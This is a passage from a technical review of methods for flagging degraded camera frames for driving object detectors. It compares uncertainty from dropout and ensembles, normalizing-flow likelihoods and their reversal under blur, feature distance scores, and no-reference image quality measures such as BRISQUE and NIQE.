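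If every pass runs the whole network, the running time grows in proportion to the number of passes. YOLOv3 needed 162 milliseconds per image on the small embedded computer that Azevedo and colleagues tested. Ten full passes take about 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. Because their dropout layers sit near the end of the network, they could compute the earlier layers once and reuse the stored result in each pass. This cut the slowdown from tenfold to two- or threefold.

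Stochastic depth in the early layers allows little such saving. The best settings that Müller and colleagues report for it all use 20 passes, although they found that varying the number between 5 and 20 had only a minor effect on the quality of the estimates. A full ensemble also multiplies training time and memory. Each of the five YOLOv3 members in the *Stochastic-YOLO* experiments took nearly five days to train on two GPUs. A variance network adds only a few outputs to a single pass, so running it takes little more computation than running an ordinary detector.

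### Disagreement and shared ambiguity

The members of an ensemble, or the passes of a dropout detector, can be uncertain in two different ways, and entropy separates them. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a car in this box?", answered yes with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Let p̄ be the average of the members' scores p_t. Then

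H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual members, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Case | Members' scores | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
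|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shared ambiguity | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clearly visible car | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Car hidden by blur | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Two members that predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two that both predict 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit in both cases. When the members disagree, more than half of that entropy is mutual information, and more training data might resolve the disagreement. When both predict 0.5, the mutual information is zero. A monitor that used only mutual information would therefore miss a smear that leaves both members at 0.5, even though such ambiguity is a typical result of degradation.

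The last row is a harder case because blur has hidden the car so completely that both members assign a probability close to 1 to background. Both entropies are lower for the hidden car than for the clearly visible one, and the mutual information is zero for both cars. An empty patch of road would produce the same values as the hidden car. Adding members would not help if they all learned to classify featureless patches as background.

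The uncertainty in a box's position can be split in a similar way. Suppose two variance networks place the left edge of a car at 100 and 110 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The average of their predicted variances is 16, and the variance between their predicted positions is 25. The total variance is 41, most of it from the disagreement between the networks, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.4 pixels. This calculation again requires a box from each network.

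### From box uncertainties to a frame score

The methods so far give one uncertainty score per box, but a monitor needs one per frame. The box scores are usually combined by taking the mean over all boxes, the maximum, or the mean over the k boxes with the lowest uncertainty, known as a top-k score.

Consider a street with four cars and a confidence cut-off of 0.5. In clear air their confidences are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. In haze they fall to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, so the detector returns only the first two. With uncertainty defined as 1 minus confidence, the frame scores are:

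| Frame score | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Maximum | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean of the two most certain boxes | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Haze lowered the detector's confidence in every car, yet the mean and maximum uncertainty fell because the most uncertain boxes dropped below the confidence cut-off. The top-2 score rose because it compares the same two cars in both frames. Removing low-confidence boxes before calculating uncertainty can therefore reverse the effect the monitor is meant to detect. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on this cut-off and call for tests without it.

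Top-k scoring for whole images comes from a 2023 paper by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. They set a task in which a detector must accept or reject each image as a whole and locate the objects in the images it accepts. The accept-or-reject decision requires an uncertainty for the entire image, which they compute from the detections the detector is most certain about. This suits the task because a usable image normally contains at least a few objects that the detector recognizes easily, so an image with none is suspicious.

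Choosing k involves a trade-off. With k = 1, a single nearby car keeps the score low even if fog has hidden every car farther away. A large k raises the score on a quiet road with one clearly visible car, because the score must include weak boxes or treat missing ones as uncertain.

If the detector returns no boxes, none of these scores exists, and engineers have to choose a value. If they choose the lowest possible score, the monitor never flags a frame in which degradation has hidden everything. If they choose the highest, it flags every empty road. In the *FogDrive* scenes, 21% of frames contain no vehicles, so with the second choice, all of these frames would get the top score when a car detector correctly returned nothing. No threshold could then give a false-alarm rate of 5%, because any threshold below the top score flags at least 21% of clean frames, and a threshold at the top score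 flags no frames, clean or degraded.

Keeping the candidate detections below the confidence cut-off gives every frame a score. YOLO11n computes 8,400 candidates for each image, according to Hofstätter. The score can still be ambiguous, since the best candidate may have a confidence of 0.05 both on an empty road and in thick fog. A monitor could also leave frames without detections above the cut-off to a method that examines the image itself, or check whether a car from a moment ago has vanished, which works only if the detector found the car before the view deteriorated.

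### Sampled detectors in fog, rain and corruption

Few experiments test whether sampling helps a detector when images change. Hofstätter trained on either Cityscapes or KITTI, two sets of mostly clear street scenes, and tested on four others. Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes add artificial weather to Cityscapes images, while BDD100K and nuImages contain real driving scenes from other places and in varied weather. His AUROC has a different meaning from the one used for monitors. It is the probability that a correct box has a lower uncertainty than an incorrect one. The results for the detectors trained on Cityscapes are:

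| Method | Foggy Cityscapes | RainCityscapes | Mean of all four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 90.5% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble of three heads | 81.4% | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| Dropout, 15 passes | 83.1% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Evidential head | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The plain confidence score did best on every test set, and again after training on KITTI. Keeping 95% of the correct boxes meant accepting an average of 51% of the incorrect ones with the confidence score, compared with 72% with dropout. The slower methods gave worse estimates, and Hofstätter could not recommend them for real-time use.

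The result is weaker evidence against sampling than it looks, because the methods also differ in how they turn class scores into uncertainty. YOLO11n scores each of its 80 classes separately, and the confidence baseline uses the highest score. For the ensemble and for dropout, Hofstätter rescaled the 80 scores to add up to 1 and took the entropy. Rescaling removes the information about how high the scores were overall. For example, a box with a score of 0.5 for "car" and about 0.0003 for each other class gets a "car" probability of over 95% after rescaling, so a box that was as likely as not to be background looks almost certain. Part of the gap may therefore come from the formula. The heads also shared a frozen backbone, which limits how far they can disagree, and Hofstätter suggests that changes in weather and location may not be the best test of epistemic uncertainty.

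For a monitor, the more serious limitation is that he scored only the boxes the detector produced. On Foggy Cityscapes, the confidence-only detector had a recall of 27.5% after training on Cityscapes and 13.4% after training on KITTI. Most real objects therefore received no correct box, and a missed object has no uncertainty to score. He also reports no uncertainty values for the original clear images, so the results do not show whether fog raised a frame's uncertainty.

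In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller and colleagues compared uncertainty before and after a distribution shift. They applied dropout, DropBlock and stochastic depth to three detectors and tested them on COCO and on COCO-O, which contains unusual versions of the same kinds of objects, including paintings, sketches and tattoos. Only the weather images in COCO-O resemble degraded camera frames. The paper's supplement gives the following values for dropout.

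| Detector | mAP, COCO | mAP, weather | Entropy, COCO | Entropy, weather | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.796 | 1.101 | +38% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.00920 | 0.01005 | +9% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | +0.6% |

Faster R-CNN's entropy can't be compared directly with that of the other two detectors, because its formula treats the classes as alternatives, while theirs average a separate entropy for each class. Within each row, mAP fell and entropy rose, as expected, but the size of the rise varied widely. RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its mAP in bad weather, but its entropy barely changed. On paintings, its mAP (0.414) and entropy (0.1000) were both higher than in bad weather, so its entropy responded more to an unusual style than to bad weather, which did more harm.

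With YOLOv8x on ordinary COCO images, stochastic depth was better calibrated than dropout. The average gap between its confidence and the actual share of correct boxes was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for dropout. But under shift, the two methods' entropies behaved almost identically, so better calibration did not make stochastic depth more sensitive to unfamiliar images.

These entropies are averages over detected boxes, so they do not show the spread between frames. They also measure total uncertainty, without separating out how much of the increase came from disagreement. The weather photographs show different scenes from the COCO photographs, and differences in content, such as the number and size of objects, could account for part of the change.

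The work of Azevedo and colleagues is the closest match to a corruption test. They ran YOLOv3, an ensemble of five and a dropout version on 14 of the 15 common corruptions at all five severities. A detector scores higher on their main measure, probability-based detection quality (PDQ), when it finds objects, assigns a high probability to the right class, and gives each box a realistic spatial uncertainty. The table shows percentages at a confidence cut-off of 0.5, with a dropout rate of 25% and no fine-tuning.

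| Measure | YOLOv3, clean → corrupted | Ensemble of five, clean → corrupted | Dropout, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 26.1 → 14.6 | 26.0 → 14.1 | 22.7 → 12.9 |
| PDQ | 9.3 → 5.4 | 19.5 → 11.5 | 20.3 → 12.5 |
| Label quality | 72.9 → 69.7 | 72.2 → 69.6 | 70.2 → 67.7 |
| Spatial quality | 18.4 → 16.1 | 49.2 → 48.6 | 45.8 → 45.0 |

The paper labels the corrupted values as ratios to clean performance, but they make sense only as average scores. If the first entry were a ratio, YOLOv3 would have kept 15% of its mAP, far less than Michaelis and colleagues found for similar detectors.

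Both sampling methods doubled PDQ on clean and corrupted images. Almost all of the gain came from spatial quality, since ordinary YOLOv3 reports no spatial uncertainty, which PDQ penalizes. The change from clean to corrupted images matters more for a monitor. The ensemble's PDQ fell by 41%, while its label and spatial quality each fell by less than 4%. Those two qualities are measured only on boxes that match a real object, whereas PDQ also counts missed objects and false boxes, so the loss must have come mainly from more missed objects or false boxes. Because the remaining matched boxes were nearly as good as before, a score based on them alone would have changed little.

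Studies of other tasks suggest that the problem isn't limited to detectors. In segmentation, *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that dropout gave lower uncertainty on corrupted images than a single ordinary network and made confident mistakes. A deep ensemble gave higher uncertainty than dropout but was still poorly calibrated. In image classification, a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, summarized by Azevedo and colleagues, found that accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates both worsened for every method as images differed more from the training data.

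None of the three detector experiments scores each frame and measures how well that score separates clean frames from degraded ones. Their results support claims about bounding boxes, and applying those claims to a monitor that judges whole frames requires a further argument.

### Whether uncertainty flags degraded frames

The usual argument for using uncertainty to detect degraded input is that degradation raises it. This holds on average in the COCO-O weather results, but not at every strength of degradation. For example, as fog thickens, a car's confidence score might fall from 0.95 through 0.5 to 0.02, while its entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 and then drops to 0.14. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 bits would raise an alarm when the score falls below 0.89 and stop when it falls below 0.11, just as the car disappears. Using 1 minus confidence avoids this reversal, provided the monitor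 keeps the candidate detection after its confidence drops below the detector's cut-off.

The argument also depends on a degraded object still producing a box. Levy Birkental and colleagues' drone detector returned none in thicker fog, and the PDQ results suggest that lost boxes may account for much of the damage across common corruptions. Uncertainty is most likely to be useful in the range between mild degradation, which barely affects the detector, and severe degradation, which leaves no boxes to measure uncertainty on. The width of this range depends on the detector, the cut-off and the size of the objects.

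Even a reliable rise in uncertainty is not enough to identify degraded frames, because uncertainty also varies between clean frames. A crowded crossing contains many half-hidden people and distant cars, while a motorway may contain two large lorries. As an illustration, if YOLOv8x's scores on clean frames were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, and bad weather shifted the whole distribution up by the 9% average rise, the AUROC would be only about 58%. Comparing each frame with earlier ones from the same street would remove some of this variation, but a change of scene would still look like a change in the weather.

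The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise that degraded frames are uncertain, because clean frames can be uncertain too. Hofstätter's confidence score was good at identifying incorrect boxes, which detectors also produce on clean frames. Alarms on those frames would be false alarms for a degradation monitor, and a score that is better at finding errors may raise more of them on clean but difficult scenes.

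A direct test would run the same scenes with and without corruption and compare sampling with plain confidence. Both methods would use the same formula for the frame score, since otherwise a difference between them may reflect how they combine boxes. The test would also include frames in which the detector outputs no boxes, because leaving them out would exclude the silent failures that motivated the monitor.

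## Density and distance from normal frames

Density and distance methods score the image itself, or the features that a network computes from it, so they can score a frame even when the detector returns no boxes and an uncertainty method has nothing to score. Engineers build a model of clean training frames, then flag any new frame that is improbable under the model or far from the clean frames. These methods need no degraded frames or object labels.

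### How a normalizing flow computes a density

Suppose a monitor measures only the average brightness of each frame. If the brightness of clean frames follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 grey levels and a standard deviation of 10, a frame at 130 has a density 90 times lower than one at 100, and the monitor can flag it. A whole image has thousands or millions of values that depend on one another in complicated ways, so a simple bell curve does not fit.

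A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers, z = f(x). Training adjusts f until the lists for the training images approximately follow a standard Gaussian, in which every number has its own bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any image:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

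The first term is the log density of z under the Gaussian, which is highest when every number in z is 0. In the second term, ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. In the brightness example, f(x) = (x − 100)/10 maps ten grey levels to one unit, so the stretching factor is 1/10 and the density at the mean is 0.399/10, or about 0.04 per grey level.

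Training maximizes the average log-likelihood, log p(x), over the clean frames. Each frame's score is −log p(x), so improbable frames score high.

The formula is practical only if the network is easy to invert and its determinant is cheap to compute. RealNVP and Glow, two common flows for images, achieve this with coupling layers. Each layer splits the values into two sets, copies x₁ unchanged and transforms x₂:

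y₂ = (x₂ + t(x₁)) · exp(s(x₁))

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from x₁. The layer leaves x₁ unchanged, so one can recompute t and s and undo the step. The log determinant is the sum of the s values.

### The argument from low density

The case for using density as a monitor rests on three premises:

1. Training raises the density of clean frames.
2. Total probability is fixed at 1, so the density of other images has to fall.
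3. Degraded frames are among those other images.

If all three premises hold, degraded frames have a lower density than clean ones, and a threshold can separate them. The third premise fails when the training set itself contains foggy or dark frames. The second is flawed because density is probability per unit of volume, so a very small region can have an enormous density and still contain almost no probability.

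Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a density can be changed to be arbitrarily high on any finite set of unfamiliar images while staying the same on every training image. The original and changed densities get the same training score, so which one a flow ends up closer to depends on its architecture and training procedure.

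In high dimensions, samples from a distribution may almost never fall near its point of highest density. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so samples lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Samples practically never fall near the origin, even though the density there is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a distance of √1000. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image, which has the highest density of any image although no sample resembles it.

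Suppose a degradation shrinks all 1,000 numbers by 10%. The frame's distance falls from 31.6 to 28.5, more than four standard deviations below the usual distance. But its density rises, so a monitor that flags only low density scores it as more normal than a clean frame.

### Why smooth images get high densities

Real flows show the same reversal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Lower scores mean more probable images. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.46, house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.39, and images of a single colour scored 0.59. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap between the photographs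 and the house numbers is about 3,300 bits, and the typical density of a house number was roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. Averaging five separately trained flows barely changed the result. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, also gave SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

Contrast is part of the explanation. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation for flows whose stretching factor is the same for every image. Under this approximation, new images get a higher likelihood if they have the same average pixel values as the training images but vary less around that average, whatever weights the flow has learned. SVHN roughly meets this condition. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood of both collections. That operation is the fog formula from the first section with mid-grey fog and the same transmission t at every pixel, so uniform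 fog can be expected to raise a frame's likelihood under such a flow.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced another cause to the coupling layers. In a common design, the two sets of values alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so each layer predicts pixels from their immediate neighbours. Where the prediction is accurate, the layer can use a large scale s without producing extreme values of z, and a large s raises the density. Suppose blur reduces the typical prediction error from 20 grey levels to 2. Then s can be ten times larger, which multiplies the density by ten for every pixel that the layer changes. Noise lowers the density because it makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours.

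The prediction also works on unfamiliar content. A flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing filled in handwritten digits just as well. When they restricted the networks inside the coupling layers, the flow assigned a lower likelihood to the digits than to the clothing. The same change to a flow trained on faces narrowed the gap, but the flow still assigned a slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces.

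*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) proposes that simple images gather in the dense part of the Gaussian, and reports supporting results from five flow architectures. This explanation fits flows with a constant stretching factor, where only the Gaussian term can differ between images. It fits the original Glow experiment less well, because there the Gaussian term was slightly lower for images of house numbers, and their higher likelihood came from the stretching term.

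### Typicality and complexity

One reply is to flag frames whose density is unusual in either direction. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues compares a batch of M images with the training average H of −log p(x), and raises an alarm when

|(1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

They set ε by drawing many batches of size M from held-out clean images and measuring how far each batch is from H. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of house-number images at M = 2 and 100% at M = 10, and about 1% of clean batches. With Glow trained on clothing images, it flagged 14% of batches of digit images at M = 2 and 100% at M = 10.

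This test is weakest on single frames, and a monitor usually has to judge one frame at a time. Ten consecutive video frames can't replace ten independent images, because their likelihoods are almost the same. The test also fails when clean and unfamiliar images have the same range of likelihoods, as happened with a flow trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

Another method, proposed by Serrà and colleagues and summarized by Kirichenko and colleagues, adjusts the likelihood by a measure of image complexity, such as the image's size after lossless compression. A house-number image that is probable only because it is simple also compresses well, so subtracting its compressed size from the flow's code length, −log₂ p(x), removes the advantage.

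Correcting the score for complexity makes sense for detecting unfamiliar content, but blur also reduces complexity. The correction may therefore cancel the change that a degradation monitor needs to detect and give the blurred frame an ordinary score. Osada and colleagues treat complexity as a separate variable, which they report eases the problem. A monitor that does this could flag unusually simple frames, but it could also flag a sharp image of a road under a cloudless sky, which is simple too.

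### A flow for fine detail

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CovariateFlow, a flow built specifically for changes in image quality. The method smooths the image with a narrow Gaussian filter to get a coarse version x_L, then subtracts x_L from the original to get the fine detail x_H, which includes edges, texture and noise. The flow models p(x_H | x_L), the density of the detail given the coarse image. It therefore only has to learn what detail normally accompanies a given coarse image, not which scenes are common. If a frame loses half its contrast, for example, its detail may be weaker than normal for its coarse shapes.

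Likelihood alone still had the old weakness. Both CovariateFlow and Glow responded strongly to noise but rated blurred and colour-shifted images as highly probable. A second score, the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image, had the reverse pattern, doing well on blur and colour changes and failing on noise. In the Gaussian example, this length equals the distance from the origin, so it is zero at the densest point. Viviers and colleagues combined both scores into a normalized score distance (NSD):

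NSD(x) = |(log p(x) − μ_L) / σ_L| + |(‖∇ log p(x)‖ − μ_T) / σ_T|

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each score on the training images. A blurred image with a likelihood three standard deviations above average and a gradient two below gets an NSD of 5, as does a noisy image with a likelihood four below and a gradient one above. Clean images would average about 1.6 if both scores were normally distributed.

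They tested the scores on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 (19 corruptions) and of ImageNet200, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs (15 corruptions). The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

| Score | Glow, CIFAR-10 | CovariateFlow, CIFAR-10 | Glow, ImageNet200 | CovariateFlow, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 57.7 | 58.3 | 36.2 | 25.5 |
| Gradient length | 41.6 | 45.5 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
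| NSD | 69.3 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 72.3 |

On ImageNet200, corrupted images usually had a higher likelihood than clean ones. Reversing CovariateFlow's likelihood score would have given 74.5% on ImageNet200, slightly better than NSD, but only 41.7% on CIFAR-10. Using a one-sided score therefore requires knowing in advance whether the degradation will raise or lower the likelihood, while using NSD does not. Viviers and colleagues attribute the likelihood score's worse performance on ImageNet200 to its having fewer noise corruptions. That can't fully explain the drop if the two test suites follow the standard lists, because noise makes up about a fifth of the corruptions in both (4 of 19 for CIFAR-10 and 3 of 15 for ImageNet200).

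With NSD, CovariateFlow's AUROC on ImageNet200 rose from 64.2% at severity 1 to 80.0% at severity 5. But at a threshold that catches 95% of corrupted images, it flagged about 60% of clean ones. NSD also requires a backward pass through the flow for every image, which adds time and memory. The test images are also far smaller than camera frames. A 1280 × 720 colour frame has 900 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and shrinking it to fit would remove much of the fine detail that the method depends on.

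### From pixels to features

Training flows on image features instead of pixels can avoid the pixel correlations that mislead them. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted flows to the resulting 1,792 features per image. A flow trained on the features of faces gave house numbers a low likelihood, with an AUROC close to 100%, whereas a flow trained on the pixels of the same faces had given house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 features and SVHN was the unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC was 73%. The number of features was more than half the number of pixel values, so the reduction in dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

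These tests concern semantic novelty, such as unfamiliar objects. A classifier learns features that distinguish a face from a house number and, ideally, stay the same when the picture is blurred or dark. The less these features change with image quality, the less useful they are for detecting degradation. Success with unfamiliar objects is therefore weak evidence that a feature-based monitor will detect fog.

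### Distance scores on features

A distance score can replace the flow. Becker and colleagues adapted five such scores to the features of the YOLOv10-m detector. Each score uses a different description of clean frames.

The Mahalanobis distance D summarizes the clean feature vectors by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a frame with feature vector z,

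D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Take two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but D is 2.1 for the first, which follows the correlation, and 8.9 for the second, which breaks it. D is equivalent to a Gaussian density, so it has the one-sided weakness described earlier. If blur weakens a network's responses and pulls the features towards their mean, D falls.

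The nearest-neighbour method (KNN) stores the vectors of clean frames and scores a new frame by the distance from its vector to the k-th closest stored one. It suits training data that form separate groups. If half the clean frames come from bright days and half from nights, their mean lies between the two groups, where there may be no clean frames. A new frame at that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even if it were far from every clean frame. The drawbacks of KNN are its memory use and search time. Storing 100,000 vectors of 512 features takes about 205 megabytes at four bytes per number.

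ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of a frame's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which clean features vary. It scales the length of this remainder and uses it as the score of an extra, "virtual" class alongside the classifier's existing classes. The frame is suspect if the virtual class gets a high probability. Object detectors produce class scores for each box instead of one set per image, so the method needs a rule for combining them.

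Gram matrices describe which features respond together. If F_i(p) is the activation of feature map i at position p, then

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

The monitor records the lowest and highest value of each entry on clean frames and adds up how far a new frame falls outside those ranges. Activation histograms count how often the activations take small, medium and large values, and compare the counts with those from clean frames. Both methods can respond to unusually weak activations as well as unusually strong ones, which may help explain why they did best among the five scores in Becker and colleagues' tests on corrupted COCO images.

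### What average pooling discards

A feature map assigns a number to each position in a grid laid over the image. Flows and most distance scores need a short vector, so engineers often replace each map with its average, which is called global average pooling. Becker and colleagues did this before fitting their flows because estimating a density at realistic image sizes requires strong compression. They acknowledge that it limits what the flows can express.

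Average pooling discards the location and spread of the activations. A map with the values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same average as one with 8, 0, 0 and 0. The diagonal of a Gram matrix distinguishes them because it contains each map's sum of squares, which is 16 for the first and 64 for the second. A histogram also distinguishes them. Noise that raises some activations and lowers others by the same amount leaves the average unchanged but widens the histogram.

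Averaging a feature map over its positions loses information, which matters most for local damage. For a 640 × 640 input, a late feature map in a typical detector has 20 × 20 positions. If mud on the lens covers four of them and reduces their activation from 1 to 0 while the rest stay at 1, the average falls by 1%, which may be less than the usual difference between two clean scenes. Gram matrices and histograms keep more information, but they also ignore location, so shuffling the positions in the same way across all maps changes neither.

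### A flow over twelve image properties

In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center compute twelve properties of each image with fixed formulas. They fit a small RealNVP flow to these properties rather than to pixels or learned features.

| Aspect | Properties |
|---|---|
| Brightness | mean grey value, a logarithmic mean labelled PSNR, share of overexposed pixels, share of underexposed pixels |
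| Spread of values | contrast, skewness, signal-to-noise ratio |
| Colour | colourfulness, saturation |
| Detail | sharpness, energy in the frequency spectrum, centre of the spectrum |

The "PSNR" here is computed without a clean original, unlike the measure of the same name in the section on corruption suites. Each property resembles a simple image-quality score, and the older quality measures BRISQUE and NIQE also rely on image statistics. Kees and colleagues define an image as good quality if its combination of properties is common in the training data, so a dark frame can have good quality if the detector was trained on many night scenes.

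The flow can detect blur because sharpness is one of its twelve input properties, and a value far below the usual range is improbable. In a flow over pixels, blur instead raises the likelihood because it makes each pixel value easier to predict. The flow over properties can also detect unusual combinations, such as a bright image with almost no contrast. However, the mean grey value and the logarithmic mean carry much the same information, so the flow has fewer than twelve independent measurements.

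Kees and colleagues normalized each property, trained the flow on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images from the United States, and used this one flow in all their experiments. They then compared its likelihoods for 100 random images each from the BDD100K test set, the Zenseact Open Dataset of European driving images, and a set made with the driving simulator CARLA. The BDD100K test images clustered at high likelihoods. The Zenseact likelihoods were more spread out, with many similar to those of BDD100K and some far lower. The CARLA likelihoods barely overlapped with those of BDD100K.

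This comparison used Zenseact and CARLA images without degrading them. Their lower likelihoods may reflect different cameras, scenery or rendering, and simulated images can be sharp. If a degradation monitor flags such a clear frame, it raises a false alarm. These false alarms matter because the system uses the same likelihood to lower the detector's confidence cut-off.

The fault test used five random images and six kinds of artificial damage, each at ten intensities:

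- Darkness, by multiplying the pixel values by a factor.
- Gaussian noise with an increasing standard deviation.
- Dirt, as semi-transparent circles of random size and shape.
- Blur, with an increasingly wide Gaussian filter.
- Lens flare, as overlaid circles of decreasing intensity.
- A rolling-shutter fault, by shifting each row of pixels sideways.

They repeated the partly random procedure ten times and plotted the median log-likelihood against intensity, with a band for the middle 50% of results. The likelihood responded to all six faults, though at very different rates, and its spread generally grew with intensity. The response to blur is notable because pixel flows fail on blur.

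Five images are too few to show how well the monitor would work. The ten repetitions vary the noise or the position of the dirt but add no new scenes. The paper reports no AUROC, false-alarm rate or miss rate for the faults. A falling curve shows that damage lowers the likelihood of these images, but a monitor needs one threshold for all scenes. If a clean but unusual street has a lower likelihood than a blurred motorway, no threshold classifies both correctly.

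Kees and colleagues repeated the fault test with features from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, in place of the twelve properties. They could not reliably detect any of the six faults and concluded that such features are unsuitable for estimating image quality. The result fits the concern that classifiers learn to ignore quality, but the test covered only one network and the same five images, and the paper does not state which layer supplied the features or how they were pooled. Becker and colleagues' distance scores on YOLOv10-m features separated corrupted from clean COCO images better than chance, so the failure does not apply to every combination of network and scoring method.

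The twelve properties each describe the whole image, so local damage may barely change them. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that local quality may matter more for detecting pedestrians and plan to compute it for individual boxes, but the detector would again have to find a box first.

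## Image quality without a reference image

Kees and colleagues call an image good if its properties are common in the detector's training data. No-reference image quality assessment (IQA) usually relies on human ratings instead. Researchers show people many distorted photographs, average the ratings for each one, and build a formula or a network that predicts the average from the image alone. The original purpose was to check whether a video stream or a phone photograph looks good. A monitor can use the predicted rating as its frame score.

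### BRISQUE and the statistics of natural images

Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, introduced BRISQUE, which builds on a regularity in ordinary photographs. The first step rescales the brightness I of each pixel by its surroundings:

Î = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

Here μ and σ are the weighted mean and standard deviation of the brightness in a 7 × 7 window around the pixel. In clean photographs, Î roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The added 1 keeps the formula stable where σ is close to zero, as in plain sky.

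Distortion changes the shape of this curve. Blur makes the peak more pointed, while noise thins the tails. BRISQUE measures the change by fitting a curve whose height is proportional to exp(−(|x|/β)^α) and recording its variance and shape parameter α. A bell curve has an α of 2, and a more pointed curve has an α of 1.

It also multiplies each pixel's Î by the Î of a neighbouring pixel, in four directions. The product is positive when both pixels are brighter, or both darker, than their surroundings. Noise makes the signs more random, and blur makes neighbours more alike. Four parameters describe the products in each direction, and these 16 plus the first two make 18. Repeating the procedure at half the resolution brings the total to 36 numbers per image.

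The last step turns the 36 numbers into one score by regression on human ratings. Mittal and colleagues used 779 versions of 29 photographs, distorted by JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, white noise, blur or simulated transmission errors. They trained on 80% of the data, tested on scenes held back from training, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The median rank correlation with the ratings was 0.94. PSNR reached 0.86 and SSIM (structural similarity) reached 0.91, although both compare the image with its clean original.

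Those test images had the same kinds of distortion as the training images. On a second database with 17 kinds of distortion, Mittal and colleagues tested only the four that BRISQUE was trained on, and the correlation was 0.90. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes BRISQUE, tells users that an image must have at least one of the distortions in the model's training set. The original training set had five kinds of distortion, which did not include fog, snow, darkness or a dirty lens.

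### NIQE and the distance from clean photographs

NIQE, the Natural Image Quality Evaluator, needs no ratings. It computes 36 features of the same kind for each patch of an image and fits a Gaussian to them, with mean ν and covariance Σ. It then compares this Gaussian with one fitted to patches of clean photographs, as *Deep learning techniques for blind image super-resolution* (2023) describes:

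D = √[ (ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂) ]

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the clean photographs and the test image. D is the Mahalanobis distance from the previous section, except that it averages the two covariances. NIQE is therefore a density-like method, but it is fitted to clean photographs in general instead of the detector's training frames. Blur raises D because it moves the shape parameters away from their usual values, so NIQE avoids the reversal seen in pixel flows, which give blurred images a high likelihood.

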